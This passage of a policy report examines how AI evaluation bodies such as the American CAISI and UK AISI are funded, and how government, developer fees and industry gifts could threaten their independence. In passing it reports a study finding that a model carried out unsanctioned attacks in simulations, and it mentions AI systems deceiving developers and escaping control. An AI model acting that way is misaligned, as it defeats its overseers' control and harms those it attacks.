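| UK AISI | About $80 million, from the ratio in ABC News | – | In force |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$10 million on average | C$50 million over five years | Announced in 2024 |
| Digital Trust Centre, Singapore | – | S$50 million | Announced in 2022 |

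American developers make most of the strongest AI models, but the American government spends a fraction of what Britain does on checking them. Differences in accounting are too small to explain the gap.

### White House control of CAISSI

CAISSI has a small budget and is getting more attention from the president's staff. In October 2026 the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed the story, they would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier.

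The Information's anonymous sources were a White House official and a senior Commerce Department official. The two former officials who later told the Associated Press about an informal reporting line also spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer the AP's specific questions. Still, current and former officials gave the two news organisations similar accounts, which are unlikely to both be wrong about the general direction.

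An informal arrangement is hard to oversee because there may be no written order to review. The 2026 spending deal restricts how the agencies it covers can reorganise or move resources, as Federal Budget IQ explains, and requires 45 days' notice of personnel actions. It is unclear whether those rules would apply to a request that staff start reporting to someone new, since this would not require changing an organisation chart or moving money.

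The centre also lacks a permanent director who could object. The head of NIST has been acting director since the last one resigned, while also running the rest of the agency. A director with a fixed term and no other job would have more time to read a draft report and would be harder to overrule.

Officials who altered a finding, as critics fear, would risk being caught, because the developer often receives the finding too, as does UK AISI when it tests a model jointly with CAISI. Suppressing a finding is much easier, because officials only have to leave the report unpublished.

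The timing does not settle whether the White House stopped CAISSI's reports. Lutnick's invitation dates from around April, and CAISSI kept publishing for about three months afterwards, releasing its assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May and its joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July. The centre has also lost staff, and with no permanent director, approvals may simply have slowed. However, both reports were about Chinese models, so their publication is little evidence that officials would let CAISSI publish bad news about an American one.

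Those who expect the centre to gain prominence have a good argument. The White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISSI's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration decides AI policy. CAISSI also has a role in the administration's framework for testing models before deployment. If a test shows that a model can break into power companies' networks, telling the national cyber director the same day is useful.

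The evidence that CAISSI will gain money is weaker. Kratsios's office has little to share because its own budget is smaller than CAISSI's. It was $8.0 million in both 2025 and 2026, with the same requested for 2027, according to the House Science Committee (2026). The White House can still ask Congress for more, and the president requested $28 million in the spring. But that was months before anyone reported the plan to move the officials, and the House committee agreed to little more than half of the request.

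The critics and the optimists could both be right, because CAISSI might become more useful to the president and less useful to everyone else. A secret briefing doesn't help a hospital that wants to know whether an AI agent is safe to connect to its systems, or a voter who wants to know whether developers are keeping their promises. In September Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and his administration has not explained how it will monitor them. CAISSI's published reports could help outsiders check on the companies, but only if they include results for American models.

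### Governments that promote and invest in AI companies

A government may want good news about AI because it has invested in AI companies. On 16 April 2026 the British government launched UK Sovereign AI, a £500 million fund for British AI firms. Global Government Forum's *UK government announces backing of British AI companies under new sovereign fund* (2026) lists the first three firms as Callosum, which makes software for running AI on different chips; Isomorphic Labs, which designs medicines; and Ineffable Intelligence, which is working on new learning algorithms.

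Besides money, the fund offers companies access to the country's largest supercomputers, research support, quick visa decisions and opportunities to sell to the government. They also get independent validation of their products and a chance to shape regulation. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology plans a related £96 million scheme of research contracts, with up to £5 million for each project. In its notice to companies, the department said that as an early customer, the government could "help to validate novel AI capabilities" and make private investment less risky.

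If UK AISI is part of that department, as it says it is, one minister is responsible both for helping British AI companies succeed and for the institute that might find their products dangerous. Placing the institute in the Cabinet Office would separate these responsibilities somewhat, but the conflict of interest would remain because the government as a whole would still gain from the investments.

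For now the conflict is small. UK AISI's best-known tests are of American and Chinese models, and none of the fund's first three companies competes directly with the developers of those models. Isomorphic Labs shares a parent company, Alphabet, with Google DeepMind, which has a research partnership with UK AISI. But a bad test result for a Google chatbot would barely affect the value of Isomorphic, which designs drugs.

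Ineffable Intelligence is a harder case. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, described it as working "at the very frontier of AI". If the company builds a model as strong as OpenAI's, UK AISI will have to test it even though its own government has invested in the company. This will happen more often if the fund picks more successful companies.

The promise of product validation could also create a conflict of interest. A favourable report from UK AISI would be very valuable to a young company looking for customers, and so to the government that backed it. UK AISI could avoid this conflict by leaving validation to someone else and testing the fund's companies only for the dangers it looks for in every developer's models.

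An investor has good reason to want honest tests, because it would rather learn of a serious flaw before customers do. So a government that has invested in a company has little to gain from a false result and may well want thorough testing. It has more reason to object to publishing the results. An auditor investigating whether the fund has influenced UK AISI should therefore compare what the institute found with what it published, as well as checking the scores.

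CAISI's budget request, like its mission, mixes promoting AI with testing it. According to NIST's presentation, the extra $17 million would help "accelerate AI innovation", spread American AI around the world and secure America's "marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". The next bullet point covers testing for cyber, chemical and biological risks. The administration has also pledged $5 billion to get scientists to use AI, while overall federal research funding was set to fall (Kovac, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, July 2026).

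If legislators fund evaluation because they expect it to help American AI sell, they may see an accurate report as a failure if it makes customers nervous. Congress could reduce that pressure by paying for promotion and testing under separate budget lines.

### Developers that lobby for the tester's budget

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wants Congress to spend more on testing OpenAI's models. On a visit to Washington in June 2026, he asked lawmakers for more money for AI testing at the Commerce Department and for more government scientists who understand cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*). He also asked them to reject proposals that would make developers get federal approval before releasing a model. Days earlier, Trump had signed an executive order asking companies to give the government their models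 for up to 30 days before full release. Participation is voluntary, and Altman wanted it to remain voluntary.

When a company lobbies for the body that tests it, any conflict of interest would lie with that body's staff. CAISI's staff might hesitate to publish a harsh report about a company that helps them get their budget. The lobbying does not by itself create a conflict, since Altman does not judge the tests.

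One test of OpenAI's lobbying is whether people with no stake in the company want the same things, and on funding they do. In April 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and 25 other organisations asked House appropriators to increase funding for NIST and the centre (ARI, 2026). The signatories included AI safety groups, consumer advocates, Carnegie Mellon University, UC Berkeley and the software company Workday. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign. Obernolte and the president also wanted a larger budget. More money for testing therefore looks like a shared interest, and lawmakers would have good reason to provide it even if Altman had not lobbied for it.

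Unlike Altman, the organisations that signed ARI's letter did not ask Congress to rule out approvals. A developer gains directly if nobody can delay its product, while the public may or may not gain. OpenAI also benefits when government experts look for flaws in its models at taxpayers' expense and leave it to decide what to do about them.

There is a reasonable argument for Altman's order of priorities. A government that required approvals today would have to rely on a centre with $10 million and no permanent director. It would probably either approve everything without proper review or delay releases for months. Even someone who wants mandatory approvals should therefore want to build up the testers first. The counterargument is that a bigger testing programme may persuade lawmakers that they have already dealt with the problem, a worry Araujo and colleagues had about voluntary arrangements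 in 2024. Which argument is right depends on what Congress would do next, which nobody can predict from the size of the budget.

A safer approach would be for lawmakers to fund CAISSI properly, because any AI policy needs good tests, and then consider approvals separately on their merits. The draft Great American AI Act instead combines several questions. It would put CAISSI into law and override many state AI laws, according to Roll Call. One supporter, the Indiana Republican Erin Houchin, complained of "a patchwork of fifty different state laws". Developers that want to escape those laws have a strong reason to support the whole bill, including the testers' budget. If negotiators later removed the override, some of that support would probably disappear.

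OpenAI's help has so far given it little leverage over CAISSI. OpenAI cannot withdraw money that Congress has appropriated, as a developer could if it were paying the tester itself. CAISSI has also not yet received a funding increase that it could credit to Altman, so an employee who softened a report to please OpenAI would not be protecting any money gained through the company's help.

Lobbying could still affect which risks the centre studies. Altman asked for experts in cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security, and the president's request has a similar list. Those are serious risks, and the centre should test for them. But if Congress pays only for experts on that list, the centre would have few people who could notice an AI system deceiving its own developer, and its reports would leave the subject out, even if everyone who worked on them was honest. Lawmakers can guard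 against this by asking people who do not build the models for advice on the list, and by leaving part of the budget for risks that the testers choose themselves.

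## Charging developers for the cost of oversight

Many regulators charge the companies they oversee so that they don't have to wait for lawmakers to pass a budget. Drug companies pay the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review their medicines, and the largest online platforms pay the European Commission to supervise them. In June 2026 two members of Congress proposed that AI developers pay towards the American evaluation body in the same way.

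Charging developers for the cost of oversight would make an evaluation body less dependent on politicians and more dependent on developers. How much that matters depends on what a developer can do with its money when it dislikes an evaluation result.

### Fees, levies and voluntary payments

A fee for a service is the price of one piece of work, such as reviewing one drug application. A levy is a compulsory charge on every company in an industry, whether or not the public body did any work for that company that year. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority funds its budget through levies on the firms it regulates. A voluntary payment is one that the company can stop making.

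Voluntary payments give a company the most leverage, because it can stop paying after a harsh report without explaining why. A company that pays a fee for a service can save money only by using the service less. Drug companies need the FDA's approval to sell a medicine in the United States, so they can't avoid its fees that way, but AI developers can turn down testing by CAISI because it is voluntary. If the centre charged $150,000 per model, the cost of a round of tests in the illustrative budget, it would give developers a new reason to refuse. It would also lose income each time one refused, so its managers would have a reason to keep developers happy.

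A developer cannot reduce its levy by refusing a test. If it wants to pay less or have a gentler evaluator, it has to wait until officials set the amount or lawmakers renew the charge, then argue its case alongside everyone else who takes an interest.

A compulsory charge still gives companies leverage if they can choose which regulator collects it. The US Office of Thrift Supervision funded itself by charging the savings banks it supervised, and a bank could come under or leave its supervision by changing its type of charter. Washington Mutual supplied 12 to 15% of the office's revenue. In *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), a US Senate subcommittee reported that examiners had found more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank from 2004 to 2008, and that the office had done little to make the bank fix them. Washington Mutual collapsed in September 2008, and Congress later abolished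 the office.

The office's leaders also believed in light regulation, so the fees were probably not the only reason for its leniency. But a regulator that fears losing a seventh of its income has a clear conflict of interest. AI developers have no rival federal evaluation body to switch to, so a levy on them would be safer than the one on savings banks.

### The fee clause in the Great American AI Act draft

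The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the discussion draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would put the centre into law through section 102, which adds a new section 5304 to an existing AI statute. Under subsection (f) of the new section, the centre's director "may establish and collect reasonable fees", so the director could also charge nothing.

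Large frontier developers and independent verification organisations (IVOs) would pay the centre. Large frontier developers are companies that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 calculations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Revenue includes that of affiliated companies, so Google's advertising income would count. IVOs are private auditors that the centre would license to check developers. The centre would take money from the auditors it is supposed to discipline, and would lose a source of income whenever it revoked a licence.

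The fees could cover whatever the centre spends on its duties under the new section and under two related parts of the bill, covering transparency and private audits. Besides testing American models, those duties include evaluating foreign competitors' AI systems, developing ways to label synthetic content and listing occupations that need AI training. OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore pay for tests of Kimi K3. Its maker, Moonshot AI, might have to pay too, since the definition does not exclude foreign companies, but collecting money from a company in Beijing would be difficult. The draft calls the charge a fee, but it is mostly a levy because developers would pay for work done for other people.

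The director would have to set fees at levels "reasonably calculated to recover, but not to exceed," the centre's costs. That stops the centre from making a profit, so it would have no financial reason to invent extra tests. The clause sets no dollar limit on the fees, so the permitted total rises whenever the centre hires more people. It also has no rule for dividing the cost among payers and no limit on any one company's share.

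The money would go into a separate Treasury account, and the director could spend it "without further appropriation and without fiscal year limitation", so unspent money would carry over. This is the most useful part of the clause for an evaluation body, because the centre could keep paying its staff and start new tests without seeking approval in a year like fiscal 2027, when Congress is late with the budget.

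But the administration could still cut off the money. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its funding from the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, without an annual vote in Congress. In February 2025 its acting director, Russell Vought, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau would not take its next instalment. The commerce secretary would appoint CAISSI's director, and a director who wanted a smaller centre could also decline to charge fees. Changing "may" to "shall", which would make the fees mandatory, would make that harder.

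The director would have to set the fees by rule, which in American law means publishing a proposal, inviting comments from anyone and responding to the important ones before the rule takes effect. Developers could comment on the fees, but so could universities and consumer groups, and all their arguments would be public. A company that still objected could sue.

The draft leaves little time for rulemaking, because all of section 5304 would expire three years after the bill became law. The commerce secretary would have up to 60 days to set up the centre and another three months to appoint a director. If the fee rule then took a year to write, the centre could collect fees for only about 19 months before its legal basis expired. Developers that disliked the centre could wait for it to expire, or offer to support its renewal in exchange for softer terms.

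The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, describes the fees as "additional" to the $100 million a year that the draft authorises for fiscal 2027 to 2029, so the sponsors seem to want them on top of tax money. But the clause doesn't guarantee this. Appropriators looking for savings could respond to $50 million in fees by cutting the centre's budget by the same amount.

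### Where the proposal stands now

The broad fee clause has not become part of a bill. On 23 July 2026, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) describes the bill as developed within the Great American AI Act framework. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that the bill turns one part of the earlier draft into legislation.

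The U.S. House of Representatives' new bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would charge a much smaller fee. Large developers would register with the Commerce Department each year, giving their addresses, main owners and contact details. The department would have to charge them enough to cover the cost of running the register. If that took two officials at $250,000 each and five developers registered, each developer would pay $100,000. A developer that paid late would face a penalty of $10,000 a day.

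The bill also changes which developers count as large. A developer would need more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. This would cover companies that spend heavily before they have many customers, which the June draft's revenue test could miss.

The registration fee could not pay for testing, and it might not help much with the bill's other work, which would fall to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticizes the bill for setting up this office in a single line of its definitions, then giving it 180 days to write several sets of rules. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan covers all nine sections but mentions no appropriation for the under secretary's office. Unless Congress provided money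 separately, the under secretary would have to borrow staff from elsewhere in the department.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), a tracking page for the bill, shows that the House referred it to two committees on the day of its introduction and lists no later action. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 dies, and its sponsors have to introduce it again. So developers currently owe CAISSI nothing, and that probably won't change for some time.

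### Dividing $100 million among five developers

Suppose Congress revived the broad fee and the centre had to raise $100 million a year from five developers with revenues of $60 billion, $40 billion, $20 billion, $10 billion and $5 billion. It could charge each developer $20 million, or charge each according to its share of their combined $135 billion in revenue.

| Developer's revenue | Equal split | As a share of its revenue | Split by revenue | Share of the centre's fee income |
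|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 billion | $20 million | 0.03% | $44.4 million | 44% |
| $40 billion | $20 million | 0.05% | $29.6 million | 30% |
| $20 billion | $20 million | 0.10% | $14.8 million | 15% |
| $10 billion | $20 million | 0.20% | $7.4 million | 7% |
| $5 billion | $20 million | 0.40% | $3.7 million | 4% |

Splitting the centre's bill equally is unfair to the smallest developer, which pays 12 times as large a share of its revenue as the largest does. If the centre divides the bill by revenue instead, each developer pays about 0.07% of its revenue, but two companies then provide nearly three-quarters of the centre's money.

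If the largest developer went to court and a judge let it stop paying until the case ended, the centre would lose $20 million under the equal split, enough to pay 80 people at $250,000 each. Under the revenue split it would lose $44.4 million, enough to pay almost 180. That might make a director nervous about publishing a report that angered the developer. Washington Mutual's share of its regulator's income was only about a third as large as this developer's share would be under the revenue split.

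A limit on each company's share would help, but some designs would raise smaller developers' bills. If no developer may pay more than $25 million, and those below the limit make up the difference in proportion to their revenue, the top three would each pay $25 million, the fourth $16.7 million and the smallest $8.3 million. The smallest developer would pay more than twice what it would without the limit.

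The Treasury could cover the difference instead. The five developers would then pay $25 million, $25 million, $14.8 million, $7.4 million and $3.7 million. Taxpayers would add about $24 million, but the centre would depend less on its biggest payer without charging smaller ones more.

The draft's revenue threshold creates a similar problem for developers just above it. If a sixth developer with $510 million in revenue were added, an equal split would charge it $16.7 million, more than 3% of its revenue, while a rival with $490 million would pay nothing. If the centre divided the bill by revenue, the sixth developer would owe about $376,000. That is a good reason to charge by revenue and deal with the concentration another way.

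### Drug review fees in the United States

The FDA is the best-studied example of an agency paid by the industry whose products it judges. In the early 1990s, it had too few reviewers, and companies waited years for decisions. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies agreed to pay for more reviewers and the FDA agreed to meet deadlines. In recent years, fees have covered about two-thirds of the cost of the FDA's human drugs programme and nearly half of its total budget. The fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.7 million in fiscal 2026, and companies also pay annual fees for drugs already on the market.

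A company pays the application fee when it applies and does not get the money back if the FDA rejects the drug, so the FDA earns nothing extra by approving it. If the fees bias the agency, they must do so in some other way, and most researchers have looked at the review deadlines.

The law expires every five years. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates fees and targets with drug industry groups, then sends Congress a letter listing its promises. The original targets were to review most standard applications within 12 months and most priority ones within six. The FDA later shortened the standard target to ten months. The median approval time for standard drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 in 2001, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times, Withdrawals, and Other Agency Activities* (2002).

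Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn (2008) found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* that after 1992 approvals bunched up in the weeks before the deadlines. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of the manufacturer later withdrawing them for safety reasons, and 4.4 times the odds of a new "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind. Few drugs get withdrawn, so the estimates were very uncertain, with a confidence interval for withdrawals of 1.3 to 27.8.

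Three FDA officials, Clark Nardinelli, Michael Lanthier and Robert Temple, replied in the same journal that some of the study's data were wrong and that the agency's records did not support the finding. Carpenter and his co-authors corrected their data, repeated the analysis and stood by their conclusion.

Later work has mostly supported them on deadlines. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter and three other colleagues, 2012) found the same pattern with more data. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration Between 2001 and 2010* (Nicholas Downing and colleagues, 2017) studied 222 new drugs and found that those approved close to a deadline had almost twice the rate of later safety problems.

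None of these studies assigned drugs to deadlines at random. A drug with confusing evidence may be more dangerous, and it also takes longer to review, so reviewers are more likely to finish just before the deadline. Some of the extra risk could therefore come from the drugs themselves rather than from rushed reviews.

Faster reviews also save lives when the drugs work. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Tomas Philipson and colleagues, 2008) estimated that the first ten years of fees saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life by getting medicines to patients sooner. Even if the fees were responsible for all the harm from drugs released in that period that companies later withdrew for safety reasons, the estimated loss was about 56,000 years of life.

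Deadlines can cause problems even without fees. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that regulators in several countries approve more drugs in December, at the ends of months and before holidays, and that those drugs had more serious side effects. No company paid for a December deadline, so officials seem to rush because they want to finish pending work. This makes it less likely that reviewers were trying to please the companies that paid them. The fees gave the industry a role in the talks where the FDA set its targets, and the targets then changed how reviewers worked.

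An AI evaluation body is even more vulnerable to deadlines than the FDA. When the FDA misses one, the drug stays off the market. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal that would require CAISI to test models before release but let developers go ahead if CAISI did not finish in time. The institute points out that the requirement would then be only as strong as CAISI's capacity. A developer negotiating over fees could weaken the tests by asking for a shorter deadline, without mentioning any particular model.

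Under the drug law, the FDA may collect fees only if Congress keeps its own spending on drug review above a minimum that rises with inflation, so appropriators can't use the fees to replace all the tax money. The AI draft lacks this protection, but Congress could add a similar condition for CAISSI in a sentence or two.

### The European Union's charge on large platforms

Article 43 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, charges the largest platforms and search engines a levy to cover the Commission's costs of supervising them. The levy applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and totalled about €45 million in its first year.

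The Commission estimates its costs for the year and divides them among the services according to their users:

charge = total cost × the service's monthly users ÷ monthly users of all the services

No company has to pay more than 0.05% of its worldwide profit from the previous year, so a company that made a loss pays nothing. The Commission charges the other companies for anything above that limit. For example, if the total is €50 million, a platform with 10% of the users would owe €5 million. If its owner made €4 billion in profit, the limit is €2 million and other companies pay the remaining €3 million.

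Meta and TikTok sued over their first charges. Meta complained that companies with huge numbers of users could pay nothing because they had made a loss, leaving others to pay too much. On 10 September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that had set the charges, but for a different reason. The Commission had put its method of counting users in those individual decisions, and the court held that such an essential part of the calculation belonged in a delegated act, a type of general rule that the European Parliament or national governments can block.

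The court left the charges in force while the Commission corrected this, for up to 12 months after the judgment became final. Without an appeal, that period ended in November 2026. The judgment did not affect the duty to pay, which Article 43 itself imposes.

An evaluation body can therefore expect developers to challenge the formula if they can't avoid the charge. The June draft leaves the whole formula to the centre's director, which makes a similar case more likely. Congress could prevent some of these challenges by requiring the director by law to divide the cost among developers according to revenue or another measure Congress chooses.

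The profit limit would work badly for AI. A limit of 0.05% of profits would allow a charge of $100 million only if the developers' combined profits reached $200 billion. Alphabet and Meta make profits on that scale, mainly from advertising. A company that makes only AI models and spends more than it earns would pay nothing, even if its model were the most dangerous one the centre tested that year.

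The EU's AI Act has no equivalent of the supervisory fee in Article 43 of the Digital Services Act. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them at their own expense and report serious incidents. When the Commission evaluates a model itself, under Article 92 of the AI Act, the developer has to give it access but does not have to pay for the Commission's staff or outside experts. The AI Act requires the Commission to write implementing rules for how these evaluations work, but those rules can't create a charge that the Act doesn't contain, so the EU's budget covers the cost.

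The Commission proposed a narrow fee in November 2025, as part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments. The Commission would check some high-risk AI systems that need an outside assessment before sale, and charge the provider for it. Like the FDA's fees, this one would pay for a service the provider can't avoid, but it would not cover testing general-purpose models for dangerous capabilities.

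### Whether developers should pay

The usual argument for fees is that the polluter should pay. Developers create the risks that make testing necessary and keep most of the profits, so it seems fair that they should cover the cost. This is a good argument for charging developers, but they need not pay the testers directly. Congress could tax developers, put the money into the general budget, and fund CAISI through appropriations. Developers would pay just as much, and the centre would not depend on any of them, though it would depend on Congress as much as it does today.

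Saving taxpayers money is a weaker argument for charging developers. A budget of $100 million a year comes to about 30 cents per American, and saving that much would not be worth it if fees made the testing even slightly less honest.

The strongest argument for charging developers is that fees provide stable funding, but the FDA's experience only partly supports it. During government shutdowns, staff paid from fees have been able to keep reviewing drugs that companies had already submitted. But the fee law needs renewing, and in September 2022 Congress waited until the last day to renew it, after the head of the FDA had warned of layoffs. A levy replaces yearly disputes over funding with less frequent ones over whether the programme should exist. Under the June draft, that dispute would come after only three years and would cover the centre as well as its funding.

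Developers would have a lot of influence at that point. They would know more about the centre's work than most members of Congress, and lawmakers would probably ask whether the companies that paid for it were satisfied. If the FDA is a guide, companies would ask for faster tests and fixed timetables, which sound reasonable and so are hard to oppose. Congress could reduce this influence by making the levy permanent and forbidding the centre to negotiate its targets with payers. It could still review the centre every few years, without cutting off its income if the review ran late.

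Small developers have the best reason to object to fees, although most of them would be exempt. A flat fee can protect large companies by making it more expensive to compete with them, and Stigler thought this was one of the benefits industries seek from regulation. The FDA addresses this by waiving the application fee for a small company's first drug. Charging by revenue is simpler because officials do not have to decide which companies deserve a waiver.

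Fees make the most sense for an evaluation body that has unreliable government funding and runs compulsory tests. CAISI's funding is unreliable, but its tests are voluntary, so a developer that resents the fee can pay it in full and still refuse to submit its next model.

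## Accepting money, computing credits and staff from companies

In February 2026, OpenAI voluntarily pledged £5.6 million to a research fund that UK AISI runs. Companies also supply evaluation bodies with computing credits, test questions and staff. Because these contributions are voluntary, a company gains leverage over any body that comes to rely on them.

### The Alignment Project's company backers

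The Alignment Project pays outside researchers to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. It began in July 2025 with more than £15 million, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* put the total at £27 million in February 2026. Four of the project's backers are large technology companies, and governments, charities and investors also contribute.

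| Company | What it gives | Joined | Connection to the models UK AISI tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | £5.6 million | February 2026 | UK AISI tests its models |
| Anthropic | Compute, according to Transformer | July 2025 | UK AISI tests its models |
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | Up to £5 million in cloud credits | July 2025 | Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic |
| Microsoft | Funding; the announcement gives no amount | February 2026 | Microsoft is a major shareholder in OpenAI |

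The entry for Anthropic comes from Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. The government's launch announcement lists Anthropic as a backer but names only AWS as a provider of compute.

Two developers pay into a fund run by the body that tests them, and the other two companies own stakes in those developers. The effect on testing is probably small, because the fund pays outside researchers and OpenAI's £5.6 million is less than a tenth of UK AISI's annual budget of about £59 million. Every planned evaluation could still go ahead if OpenAI withdrew.

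Pressure could still come through ministers, who control the rest of UK AISI's budget. When David Lammy, the deputy prime minister, announced the money, he said OpenAI's and Microsoft's support would be "invaluable". A harsh report on OpenAI the next month would have embarrassed him as well as the company. But in September 2026 UK AISI published an unflattering study of GPT-6 Astra, which had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations. The study shows that the gift did not stop UK AISI from publishing criticism, though one study can't rule out that it softened something else. Anthropic's support did not guarantee cooperation either, since the company reportedly kept Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI that same month.

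Funders may have more influence over the grants themselves. The fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Shortlisted applicants had four weeks to improve their proposals with help from an assigned sponsor, and a panel that excluded those sponsors then judged the revised proposals. But the rules in the UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply* also let each funder score proposals by its own criteria and set its own grant terms. For-profit applicants face extra conditions from the funding partners, according to the UK government's *The Alignment Project*.

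OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money does not influence selection and only pays for more of the projects that had already passed review. The timetable supports this for the first round, since applications closed in September 2025 and UK AISI planned to decide by mid-November, three months before OpenAI announced its grant. In any later round, the published rules would let OpenAI score proposals from the start.

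Some of the project's expert advisers have ties to AI companies or to a grant recipient. The UK AI Security Institute says the advisers guide the fund's direction and research focus. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, sits on OpenAI's board, and Sydney Levine works at Google DeepMind. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit that won one of the first 60 grants. Bengio may have had no say over LawZero's proposal, because expert reviewers and a moderation board judged the full proposals, but his two roles still create a conflict of interest unrelated to company money.

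### Who pays for the models under test

In *The Alignment Project*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tells potential recruits that its staff get "priority access to top models". AISI could be getting that access for free, at a discount or at full price. It puts the token cost of one long attempt at a cyber range at $85, but that figure doesn't show who paid. CAISI tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services, which normally bill for each token, but a developer can cover a customer's bill with credits. An auditor should ask both bodies for their invoices and any credit agreements.

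An unreleased model has no list price yet, so free use is the easiest arrangement. An evaluation body that wanted to pay could agree to be billed at the launch price once the developer announced it.

Testing 24 models a year cost $3.6 million in the illustrative budget. That is less than 5% of what UK AISI spends, so the British institute could pay full price for everything with little effect on its budget. But $3.6 million is more than a third of CAISI's $10 million, enough to employ 14 of the 40 people that the $10 million could pay for. The American centre therefore has a much stronger reason to accept free tokens, and would find them harder to replace.

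### What a gift can change without any instruction

Suppose a research team can afford five attempts at each task with each of four models. One developer then donates enough credits for 20 attempts with its own model. The comparison is no longer fair, even though the developer hasn't asked for a favourable result. If every model succeeds at a task one time in ten, the team has a 59% chance of missing that ability in a rival's model but only a 12% chance in the donor's.

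The extra attempts allowed by the donation would make the donor look worse than its rivals on a test of dangerous capabilities and better on a test of useful skills. The team can fix this by comparing all four models on the same number of attempts and reporting the extra attempts separately.

The effect on researchers' habits is harder to fix. The Alignment Project can give researchers cloud credits and API credits, which pay for using a developer's models over the internet. A team that has spent a year building software around one company's free models will probably use them in its next study too, because switching would mean rewriting the software and paying for another company's models.

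Money can also affect which questions researchers ask. The Alignment Project funds research on making AI systems safer, and developers can use the results in their products. The public benefits too, so there's nothing wrong with that. But a researcher who wanted to check whether OpenAI and Anthropic had kept their past safety promises would probably need other funding.

Fewer than 8% of applicants won a grant. At those odds, a researcher might drop an idea that could annoy a funder, and there would be no application to show it. OpenAI says it wants to encourage the opposite, including work that would matter if today's main methods stop working. The first grants cover a wide range, and two of them don't look like projects a developer would have designed for its own convenience. One went to economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, and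 the other to researchers at Stanford who want to make the results of training easier to predict.

A donor could also withdraw before the projects it funds are finished. OpenAI's contribution is about a fifth of the fund, enough for 12 average-sized grants. Most projects last about a year, and UK AISI pays monthly for work already done. If a donor paid in instalments and stopped halfway, UK AISI would have to cover the gap or leave researchers unpaid. An intermediary, the charity Renaissance Philanthropy, helps to administer OpenAI's grant. Such an intermediary protects researchers best if it holds the whole sum from the start.

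In February 2026 the government promised a second round of the fund for that summer. UK AISI now thinks it is unlikely to run a similar programme this year, though it expects to offer other academic grants. The change may be unrelated to the donors, but a laboratory that had hired people expecting a second grant would now have to find other money.

In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) argue for keeping industry money out of a related field, the monitoring of AI systems that have escaped human control. They call sustained funding from outside the industry the most valuable structural change available. This is informed opinion based on a literature review and 14 expert interviews, and they did not measure the effect of funding. Their argument is also more persuasive for monitoring than for most of the Alignment Project, because a monitor has to report on particular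 companies, unlike an economist writing about incentives.

### The American consortium and Scale AI's chemistry test

CAISI, the American centre, tests AI developers' models and is also supposed to be the developers' partner. When the Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI in 2025, NIST (2025) described the new centre as industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing and collaborative research.

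Much of that collaboration takes place under cooperative research and development agreements. Both the federal laboratory and its partner can contribute staff, equipment and facilities, but money can go only from the partner to the laboratory. The law allows the laboratory to keep some commercially valuable results confidential for up to five years.

The centre's industry consortium began in February 2024 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium, with more than 200 members, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta as well as universities and civil society groups. NIST had invited organisations to contribute expertise, models, data, computing facilities, or space for meetings and visiting researchers. With so many members, the centre depends little on any one of them for advice, but a member that lends a large computer or an unreleased model is much harder to replace.

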